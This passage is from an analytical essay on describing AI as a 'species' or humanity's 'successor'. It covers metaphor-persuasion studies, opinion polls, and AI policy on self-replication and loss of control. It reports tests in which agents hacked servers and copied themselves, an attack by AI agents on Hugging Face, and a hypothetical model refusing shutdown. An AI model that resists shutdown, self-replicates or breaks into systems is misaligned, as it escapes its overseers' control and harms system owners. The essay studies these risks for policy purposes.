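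Torres is right that "successor" covers humans who have changed as well as machines that were never human, and that a journalist who looked only for the machines would miss much of what people in the industry hope for. But calling all these people "pro-extinctionists" implies that they want humanity to go extinct, which many of them deny. The prediction that posthumans would get rid of us may be correct, and that would be a serious criticism of these people's plans, but it wouldn't show that they want it to happen. The prediction also depends on the assumption that beings with human pasts would feel nothing for the parents and friends who stayed as they were.

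Voluntary and forced succession also differ in the harm they do. If every human chose over several centuries to move into a machine, our species would disappear without anyone being killed, provided the copies really were the same people. If AI displaced us against our will, billions would die or lose their say in the future. Objections about consent apply fully only to forced succession, although a voluntary change could still put heavy pressure on people who refused it.

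### The 2026 dispute

In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just a boot loader for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented the post as a recasting of his 2014 warning. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further and wrote that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

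The post doesn't quite say that, since it gives a condition for success if we are a boot loader but leaves open whether people would still be around to enjoy it. Musk's later interviews suggest that he expects humans to lose control but doesn't want them to disappear. According to 虎嗅网, he said in a podcast released on 20 October that humans could not feasibly stay in charge of far more intelligent machines, which might treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In the December interview he said he was still on the human team and hoped that superintelligent AI would look after humanity.

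*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar attitude in someone building AI at a large company, who said that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but could see no alternative. Teslo distinguishes this attitude from that of the few who welcome human extinction, such as Ginevra Davis, who wrote in Arena Magazine that "man evolved to mine the silicon". In Teslo's experience, many more people hold a view Teslo calls "handoverism": they want humanity to survive but expect or even hope to hand its direction over to AI.

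Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI and had sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company slide from several years earlier, which came out in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

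Executives at rival companies had already objected to such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He opposed letting AI govern society but favoured letting it do certain tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free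 will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

The executives were arguing about delegation, and none of them argued that AI should replace humanity. All of their companies sell systems that take over decisions. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but some of his own examples fall between the two. Passengers in a driverless car still choose where to go, and a legislature can ban the cars. An AI that decided how to distribute a country's income would be governing, even if the job began as an administrative task. A good way to tell governing from doing a task is to ask whether people could take the decision back and would still understand enough to know when they should.

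Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". People might live very well under such an AI, but it would have replaced them as the leading form of life, so his position comes close to successionism even though nobody dies. Teslo asks how anyone could become sure enough that the AI was benevolent, and at what point the rest of humanity would give its consent. The first question is especially hard because an AI that only seemed to care about people could pass the same tests as one that did.

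### What would safety work aim for?

People who disagree about succession can use the same word, "aligned", for very different systems:

| Aim | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can correct AI, switch it off and take back decisions | AI resists correction, even for good reasons |
| Benevolent handover | AI governs well and really cares about people | AI that only seemed to care gains power |
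| Merger | People who want to can join with machines and remain themselves | The copies behave like the originals but feel nothing |
| Worthy successor | A conscious AI that keeps developing takes over | An AI that feels nothing takes over, or AI remains a tool for ever |

A model that refuses to let its developers switch it off fails by the standard of human control, whatever its motives. Someone looking for a worthy successor might see the same refusal as a sign of maturity, if the model had good reasons. Researchers pursuing human control would therefore try to train the behaviour away, while those seeking a successor would first want to know whether the model was conscious and what it valued. Most safety researchers would consider permanent human control a success, but it is a failure by Faggella's standard.

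Musk's approach shows how expecting to lose control of AI can change safety work. He said in his October interview that developers should build in a desire for truth and a curiosity about the universe, so that AI would see human civilisation as worth preserving. This replaces the goal of making AI obedient with the goal of keeping it interested in humans. But curiosity would protect humans only if the AI also cared about their welfare. People have long been curious about chimpanzees, and have kept them in laboratories as well as in reserves.

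These aims conflict less over the next few years than over the long run. People who want AI to govern, to merge with us or to succeed us in space all need ways to find out what a system values, and need humans to remain able to stop it if those values are bad. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible in the universe, including digital ones, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify delaying space colonisation by more than ten million years. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while a bad successor could waste all of it. A successionist who accepts that reasoning has at least as much reason as anyone else to want more time, and Faggella has argued for international coordination to avoid a race. Successionists and their opponents would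 still disagree over proposals to ban superintelligence outright, because a permanent ban would also prevent a good successor.

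## Do these framings change what people think about AI?

Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can change people's views on policy, but their best-known experiments are about crime, not about calling AI a new species or humanity's successor.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When they asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police and jails, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others mainly suggested reforms, such as better schools and less poverty. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them most, and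 the great majority pointed to the statistics.

The researchers had asked other people how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus. They said they would hunt down the beast, but would find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading. Readers of the crime report seem to have applied the same solutions to crime. In a second experiment, changing a single word in the first sentence had almost as large an effect. But seeing "beast" or "virus" in a vocabulary exercise before reading the report made no difference, and in another experiment the metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next.

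In two of the experiments, the metaphor shifted answers by about 18 percentage points or more, while Republicans differed from everyone else by about 8. If metaphors for AI worked the same way, calling AI a species at the start of an article could affect readers' views on it more than their party does.

Later studies make that doubtful. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had compared the two metaphors only with each other. They added a version that called crime a problem, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments. The first three had only about 250 people each and could have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026.

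Reading about crime changed people's views, whichever version of the report they read. In the first American experiment, the average preference for enforcement, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards. An article about dangerous AI might similarly alarm readers whether or not it used the word "species".

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the disagreement came from one of the five policies people could choose, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement, but people's ratings of them had fallen from 59 in 2011 to 37 by 2014, on a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement). When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programmes as reform, the metaphor had a small effect of about five points in the expected direction. Under the old coding,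 it had seemed to have the opposite effect. The result is weak evidence because its direction depends on how researchers classify one answer.

Their new experiment without the disputed option is better evidence. It asked people to choose between street patrols and better education, and the beast group chose patrols more often:

| Experiment | People | Beast: favoured enforcement | Virus: favoured enforcement | "Problem": favoured enforcement |
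|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, repeated metaphor | 485 | 74% | 56% | not tested |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | not tested |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% | not tested |

The gap in the last experiment was less than half as large as in the first, and much smaller than the 22-point gap between Republican and Democratic participants. A small German study was also inconclusive. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) found an effect among 115 people when they left out the quarter who had suggested enforcement and reform equally, but not when they included everyone.

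These results suggest that a metaphor can sometimes change people's views on policy by a few percentage points. The effect could be larger for AI. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors matter only when readers need them to understand the subject, and most people already understand crime. AI is less familiar, although many people now use it often enough to have opinions of their own.

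### Which metaphors do people use for AI?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of how metaphors affect policy. As Making Science Public's *ai metaphor studies an overview* (2025) explains, he sorted them into five groups by which aspect of AI they emphasise, such as what it is, how it works or how people relate to it. The biological framings belong to more than one group, since "species" describes what AI is, "evolving population" describes how it changes, and "successor" describes its relation to us.

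Maas argues that metaphors matter at several stages, from designing a technology to setting the regulatory agenda. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, he thinks that terms such as "critical strategic asset" and "our creation" are neither strictly right nor wrong, but that the choice between them could determine what AI policy looks like. An official who thinks of AI as a strategic asset may ask how to stay ahead of other countries, while one who thinks of it as a creation may ask what its makers owe the public. A metaphor could therefore affect policy without changing voters' views. Maas's review helps identify the conclusions people might draw from each metaphor, but surveys and experiments are needed to find out how many people draw them.

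Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected the answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted them into 20 categories, using software and then their own judgement. The most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, and a search engine, at 9%. Only a few categories were biological:

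| Category | Share of answers | What people had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 4% | Something that learns from those around it |
| Lifeform | 2% | A plant or ecosystem that grows, perhaps beyond human control |
| Animal | 2% | Usually a pet in training, but sometimes a tame wolf that could turn dangerous |

None of the survey's 20 categories of metaphor was a rival species or an heir to humanity. Even the biological metaphors were fairly friendly on average, and "thief" was the only category that scored as cold rather than warm. This suggests that few Americans thought of AI as a rival species at the time. But the researchers asked how AI works, and people might have chosen more threatening metaphors if asked where AI is heading. The survey also ended almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

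People's metaphors were related to how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, race, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphor categories, and then scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem, raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

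Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't show whether the metaphors affected people's behaviour. Someone who already trusts AI may call it a friend for that reason. The survey also measured trust and willingness to use AI rather than support for regulation, and a person can trust a chatbot with a recipe while wanting strict rules for its maker. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred AI agents described with metaphors that suggested less competence. That research comes closer to testing how descriptions of AI affect people, but it concerns their reactions to a product.

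None of these studies tested the effect of calling AI a species or a successor. The experiments that changed the metaphor were about crime, and people chose their own metaphors in Cheng and colleagues' survey about AI.

### What polls can and can't show

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards, even if the standards slowed development. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

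Journalists sometimes treat such figures as proof that a message has worked. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) presented a Politico poll as showing that most Americans were "buying" AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. But in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can believe a warning from someone they distrust, but they may also fear AI for other reasons.

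By late September, Americans had heard about the Hugging Face attack, read warnings from people who worked on AI, and perhaps heard AI called a second species. A single poll can't separate these influences, because it has no comparison group that heard the same news without the metaphor. Asking people whether they had heard the phrase wouldn't solve this.

People who have heard AI called a species could be more concerned about AI even if the phrase has no effect on them, because people who follow AI news may be both more concerned and more likely to have heard it. Suppose half of all adults follow AI news, and 84% of them are concerned, compared with 62% of the rest. Overall, 73% are then concerned, as in the Quinnipiac poll. Suppose also that 80% of those who follow the news have heard the phrase, compared with 20% of the others, and that hearing it doesn't change anyone's level of concern.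 Then 79.6% of the people who have heard it are concerned, compared with 66.4% of those who haven't, a difference of about 13 points.

Opinions can also affect which metaphors people choose. Thibodeau and Boroditsky observed that US incarceration rates more than quadrupled after Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s. But a government that already wanted longer sentences would have been more likely to talk about war. Similarly, people who already fear AI may find it natural to call it a rival species.

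Changes over time are slightly more informative. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Pessimism had grown before the summer's incidents and the wave of species talk that followed, and it was no higher afterward. Before the summer, many people also wanted more regulation. In a February to March survey of 1,330 adults, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither question was about human survival, though, so fear of extinction could still have risen over the summer.

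Fear has also risen unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals after 2023, but stayed at about 45% among conservatives. Liberals may have heard different messages than conservatives did, reacted differently to the same ones, or changed their minds about the companies that make AI, and the poll results fit all of these explanations.

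In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of people said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This is one hint that the species framing has not taken over public thinking, because someone who thought of AI mainly as a rival species would probably choose the second answer. But people can worry about both, and a third of the public is still a large share.

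### An experiment that could answer the question

To find out whether species language changes opinions, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read it or not. They could write three versions of a short article about recent AI systems, changing only whether the first sentence calls AI a new technology, a new species or humanity's successor. The crime experiments suggest that the description would have the most effect at the start of the article.

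People who use these words usually give an argument with them, such as Max Tegmark's claim that the smarter species tends to dominate. Half the readers of each version should therefore also see a paragraph arguing that more capable beings tend to take control, written without the words "species" or "successor". Researchers could then measure the effect of the description separately from the effect of the argument.

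The neutral version would be hard to write. Thibodeau and Boroditsky warned that replacing a metaphor with plain language also changes how vivid and alarming a text is. "Species" may sound more dramatic than "technology". A fourth version could use a dramatic description from outside biology, such as a new kind of weapon, after a separate group had confirmed that it sounded about as alarming as "species".

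Researchers should also choose questions whose answers have room to change. Because 86% of Americans already support independent safety standards, that figure has little room to rise. A better question would be whether companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, which 30% chose in the Quinnipiac University Poll. Researchers should also ask about AI rights, because species language might increase sympathy as well as fear. Mustafa Suleyman, who once called AI a new digital species, later worried that people would campaign for its rights. Researchers should decide how to classify every answer before they collect data, to avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch.

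The experiment would have to be large. Suppose one description raised support for stopping development from 30% to 35%, about as big as the smaller effects in the crime studies. Researchers would need about 1,400 readers for each description, or 5,600 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether the description has more effect when the argument accompanies it would take several times as many.

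Even a clear result would not show how much of the public's current fear comes from the metaphor, because that also depends on how many people have heard it. If reading the metaphor once raised concern by five points and a third of adults had come across it, it would account for fewer than two of the 73 points in the Quinnipiac poll. Hearing it repeatedly might have a larger effect, but people also hear AI described as a tool or an assistant, which might offset some of that effect. Researchers could test both possibilities by showing some readers competing descriptions and surveying everyone again a few weeks later.

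## How have these framings entered law and policy?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have been writing rules about AI that copies itself. These rules contain almost no evolutionary theory. They usually list self-replication alongside hacking and weapons design, and where they give a reason for concern, it is that people might lose control of a system. Descriptions of AI as a species appear mainly in arguments for new laws.

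### One phrase, several documents

In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for several dangers, including the capacity to "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". Three months later, the G7 group of wealthy democracies published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code under which developers are asked to pay attention to the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the code as building on G7 members' existing policies, which is consistent with the similar wording.

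The G7 code lists self-replication as one of seven risks, between interference with critical infrastructure and harmful bias, but does not explain why it would be dangerous. *G7 warns of AI self replication risk*, an article from the Australian Computer Society, read the list as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. That reading is possible, but the G7 asked for the same testing and safeguards for self-replication as for the other risks.

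The European Union's AI Act (2024) repeats the phrase word for word in Recital 110. A recital explains a law's purpose but imposes no duties. The Act's articles do require makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the recital helps to interpret that term. Its stated reason for including self-replication is that this is one of the risks that "international approaches have so far identified".

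The phrase "training other models" may cover more than the drafters intended. Developers routinely train one model on another's output, and the new model can pick up traits from the old one this way. An evolutionary biologist might be more interested in this than in exact copying, because the new model differs from the old one. Nothing in either document suggests that the drafters had heredity in mind.

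In Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covered new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. It comes close to requiring that people control how AI systems reproduce and change, but the scientists cited cooperation between Cold War rivals to avoid nuclear war as their precedent, rather than anything in biology.

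DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* raised the question of how soon an AI coding tool could replicate or improve itself. Agents have since copied themselves in tests, usually because researchers told them to. Those agents had explicit human approval, but so would an agent that a criminal released on purpose. A red line that depends on human approval would therefore need to specify whose approval counts.

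The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, lists self-replication as a possible source of "loss of control". The code defines this as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Deception, power-seeking and self-improvement are in the same category. A single system could do any of these things, and the definition does not address whether a population of systems is changing over time.

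### Company thresholds

AI companies' own safety frameworks describe abilities that would trigger stricter precautions. Three leading developers began with a threshold related to replication and later gave it less weight:

| Company | Early version | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: the highest risk level included a model that could "profitably replicate and survive in the wild" with little human instruction | April 2025: replication became a research topic, while AI self-improvement became one of three closely tracked risks |
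| Anthropic | September 2023: success on half of a set of replication-related tasks would trigger stricter safeguards | October 2024: similar abilities would prompt further testing, and new thresholds covered AI research |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: one threshold was a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware | February 2025: that threshold disappeared, while those for AI research remained |

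DeepMind's September 2025 version added another concern about control, that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct it or shut it down.

OpenAI wrote of survival in the wild, and METR called the ability in question "autonomous replication and adaptation". These terms sound Darwinian, but adaptation here means solving the problems an agent meets as it spreads, which a biologist would call learning. An agent could pass such a test even if all its copies were identical, with no variation for natural selection to act on.

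The shift towards AI research is closer to an evolutionary concern, although the companies did not present it that way. A model that designs its successor introduces new variation and passes on some of its own traits. The company still selects among the results, as long as its staff understand them well enough to choose.

The shift also makes practical sense, because a model that can do AI research can probably work out how to install itself on a server. But a model that can copy itself can't necessarily do AI research. In Palisade Research's tests in May 2026, an open-weight model with only 27 billion weights broke into prepared servers and copied itself, though it was nowhere near able to replace a research laboratory. A threshold based on automating research would miss such a model. This gap matters less for the companies' own best models, because those normally can't read their own weights.

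### Proposals to stop

Species language is much more prominent in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre argues that governments should prevent anyone from building AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants AI to remain a tool "rather than a new species that replaces and eventually supplants us". He warns that superhuman AGI would be "not just a second species but a replacement species".

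He thinks such systems would have goals and abilities beyond ours, and that nobody can control something they can't understand or predict. His argument has little to do with reproduction. He adds that many dangers would remain even if developers could make AI do what people want. For example, a few companies could absorb much of the economy, or a country might go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

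Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Governments would require companies to measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Law, and security features built into chips, would cap that computing power.
- Developers of systems with all three of his properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.
- The most dangerous systems would need the strongest safety guarantees before anyone could develop or deploy them.

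Someone who thought the word "species" was nonsense could support all four. The first would also help with evolving AI, because every copy has to run on a chip. Caps would help only if regulators added up the computing power used by all the copies. If the law allowed each system 1,000 units, 10,000 copies using one unit each would together use ten times the limit, while each copy stayed far below it.

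The species framing also changes who the competitor is in Aguirre's argument. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If China is the rival, the natural response is to build faster. Aguirre says the inevitable winner of the race is "AI itself", in which case building faster only helps the competitor. That conclusion needs evidence that AI would escape its owners' control or make them irrelevant, which the species framing doesn't provide.

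The most drastic proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, does not use the comparison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it that same month. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would permanently ban systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, as well as systems that can work out how to destroy humanity or deprive it of power and can carry out the plan. Developers would also have to pause work on any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the scale at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

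In an earlier, broader outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar included systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. They compared the maximum sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill's sponsors base their case on the concern that humans could not control a superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Sanders) presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders asked in an interview whether people really wanted a superintelligence that could act independently of them (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent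 AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects this campaign and a parallel one in Britain with fears that AI will escape human control.

The bill also bans systems that show any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call names three more, which cover systems that help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. An AI that copied itself as Palisade's agents did would show the hacking trait, so the ban would cover it at least indirectly. Self-modification and automated research are the traits nearest to an evolutionary concern, since both produce new variants. But the ban depends on what a system can do, so it would apply to a system with either trait even if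 that system had produced no descendants.

Reason objects that the bill would punish people for what an AI might lead to. The bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and its sponsors have said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. By the sponsors' description, the leading companies would already be breaking the law.

The sponsors could reply that this is intentional and that laws often restrict dangerous ingredients. Governments, for example, control enriched uranium before anyone has built a nuclear bomb with it. But inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, while "could lead to" sets no measurable threshold. The phrase wouldn't cover a spelling checker that deceived nobody, but it might cover a model that bluffed well at poker.

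Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term once without defining it. A narrower law would have to define it, and the definition could depend partly on who is doing the breeding. For instance, the law might allow AI to write code for its successor but require people to set the tests and decide which version to keep.

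One bill openly borrows the species argument. The Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* warns that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives. It adds that the last new level of intelligence on the planet appeared when our ancestors met the Neanderthals, for whom this "didn't work out well". Nate Soares, who made human evolution central to his own argument that AI is dangerous, helped to develop the bill. The Neanderthal comparison is not clear-cut, because researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals died out, and most people alive today carry some of their DNA.

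Sherman's bill would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology into ways of detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication. In these two cases, at least, the more biological language did not come with the stricter policy: the bill with the most biological language offers research grants, while the one that could send people to prison relies on the idea of loss of control.

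### What an evolutionary rule would look for

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use evolutionary theory to argue that people should have central control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh reply that regulators first need a way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require such control. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing tests. It would examine the whole system around a model for the five properties that could turn it into a lineage: copying, inheritance, variation, selection and outside access.

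Suppose an insurance company runs 1,000 sales agents on one model that has passed every safety test. Each night, software replaces the 100 agents that sold least with new ones, and gives these reworded versions of the instructions used by the 100 that sold most. The weights never change, so the model would get the same test results in December as in January. But by December the instructions have been through more than 300 rounds of selection, and if exaggerating what a policy covers helps to sell it, more agents are probably doing so. An evolvability assessment would identify the risk in January, because the nightly routine has all five properties.

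Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and deployment settings. An investigator could use these records to find the night when the exaggeration first appeared and every agent that inherited it. The G7 code already encourages developers to make their datasets and decisions traceable during development. Lineage records would extend this traceability to variants that arise after release.

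The proposed release thresholds are meant to keep variants from spreading unsupervised. No agent could acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its maker could revoke. Agents would run in sandboxes, and an independent party would log their riskiest actions. Before release, developers would check that shutdown still worked in unfamiliar conditions.

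These precautions are sensible, but none sets a limit on how much evolution is acceptable. Many ordinary businesses have all five properties in some form, since they launch agents automatically, test different prompts and keep the ones that sell best. A yes-or-no checklist would treat a pizza company's chatbot much like a program that searches for vulnerable servers.

Public health has a threshold of the kind Rana and Singh are looking for. The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus, which occasionally spreads between people and regains the ability to paralyse. Laboratories sequence polioviruses from patients and sewage. If a type 1 or type 3 virus differs from the vaccine strain by more than 1% in one stretch of its genome, they classify it as vaccine-derived and health authorities investigate. The rule works because mutations accumulate at a fairly steady rate, so a 1% difference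 means the virus has been spreading for about a year.

AI has no such clock, because an agent's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the number of edits, and a single edit can change it completely. Regulators could instead count the generations since a person last reviewed the system, or measure how many new copies each copy starts on average. Nobody has worked out at what level either number becomes dangerous, though an average above one new copy per copy on computers the owner doesn't control would be a good reason to act.

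### Can any of this work for open weights?

These proposals are hard to apply to openly released weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A company can revoke a signed agent on its own servers, but someone with the weights can remove the signature check and keep running the model. Lineage records would also have large gaps, since many models on Hugging Face already have no recorded parent.

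A more basic difficulty is timing. Rana and Singh want to assess the system around a model, but when a developer releases open weights, other people have yet to build that system. The weights alone don't reproduce, vary or compete. A regulator would have to guess what users might build, and the obvious way to guess is to measure what the model can do. The evolvability assessment would then turn back into a capability test just when it was supposed to add something beyond one.

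Reason reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. Read literally, this could make a hobbyist a criminal for keeping a laptop copy of an open-weight model that is good at hacking. The bill would not affect copies in countries without such a law.

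The bill's pause might not cover the open-weight model that set up a chain of copies across four countries in Palisade's test. That model has 27 billion weights. A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations per weight per token of training text. If the model learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly half the bill's threshold.

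Rules for whoever supplies the computers look more promising. A cloud company can require a legally responsible customer for every machine it rents out, whichever model runs on it and wherever the weights came from. That would enforce the ban on agents acquiring cloud computers by themselves, and nobody would have to recall the weights. It wouldn't stop agents that break into machines, but computer security and laws against hacking already address that problem, and few poorly defended machines have suitable chips.

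Central control of reproduction could extend to a ban on openly releasing models above some level of ability. The best argument for a ban is that a release can't be undone, whereas a delayed model can still be released later. The best argument against it is that someone would have to hold that control. Aguirre considers the concentration of AI in a handful of giant companies a danger in itself, and a rule that let only those companies copy capable models would concentrate it further. A ban would also limit outside research, since Pan and colleagues and Palisade could test self-replication only because they were free to copy the models' weights.

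### How much precaution?

Rules like these would impose burdens now to prevent a danger that may be distant or may never arrive. Müller and two colleagues defend them with the precautionary principle, as governments stated it in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The declaration refers to preventing environmental degradation, which Müller and colleagues openly replace with "the potential damage".

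They then go well beyond Rio, writing that because the possibilities include the collapse of human society, "the only acceptable action" is to plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Rio rules out one excuse for delay but still requires that a measure be worth its cost, a requirement that planning for the worst removes.

Critics of strong precaution, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, point out that precautions have worst cases too. Some experts fear that AI will escape control, while others fear that a worldwide system for controlling it would give one government or company permanent power over everyone else. Considering only the worst cases gives no way to choose between these risks, so people also have to ask how likely each one is.

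Boudry expects that obedient AI can help hunt down feral AI, so he could also argue that rules slowing the development of obedient AI might leave people less able to defend themselves.

Müller and colleagues also say that they and Dan Hendrycks, a leading AI safety expert, share an "intuition" that governments should act immediately. Because their paper drew on Hendrycks's, this agreement does not amount to two independent pieces of evidence. It is also odd to rely on intuition in a reply whose title calls the threat too grave to be left to intuition.

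Their better argument for regulating early is that the harm from waiting could be irreversible. If governments regulate too early, they can relax the rules later and recover much of what was lost. If an AI population starts spreading across the world's computers, governments may never be able to restore the previous situation. Waiting for a clear warning is risky because AI development lacks openness and progress could become self-accelerating.

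That argument supports some measures much more than others. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. Lineage records that cost $1 billion a year would pay for themselves if they reduced the annual chance of disaster by one in 10,000. A pause that cost $1 trillion a year would have to reduce it by one in ten. For someone who thinks the loss would be a hundred times greater, because society might collapse, a reduction of one in 1,000 would be enough to justify the pause. Most of the disagreement about a pause is therefore about how bad the worst case would be and how likely it is, while the case for records holds under a wide range of assumptions about both.

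### Who is responsible for an evolving machine?

In *Engineering and Responsibility*, a short blog post from 2025, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to talk of "human-AI co-evolution". She dislikes applying biological metaphors to systems that people engineer, because the power to engineer them brings a kind of responsibility that we don't have towards true evolution. Even if AI changes which human genes become common, she considers that closer to engineering too, since people are aware of what they are doing.

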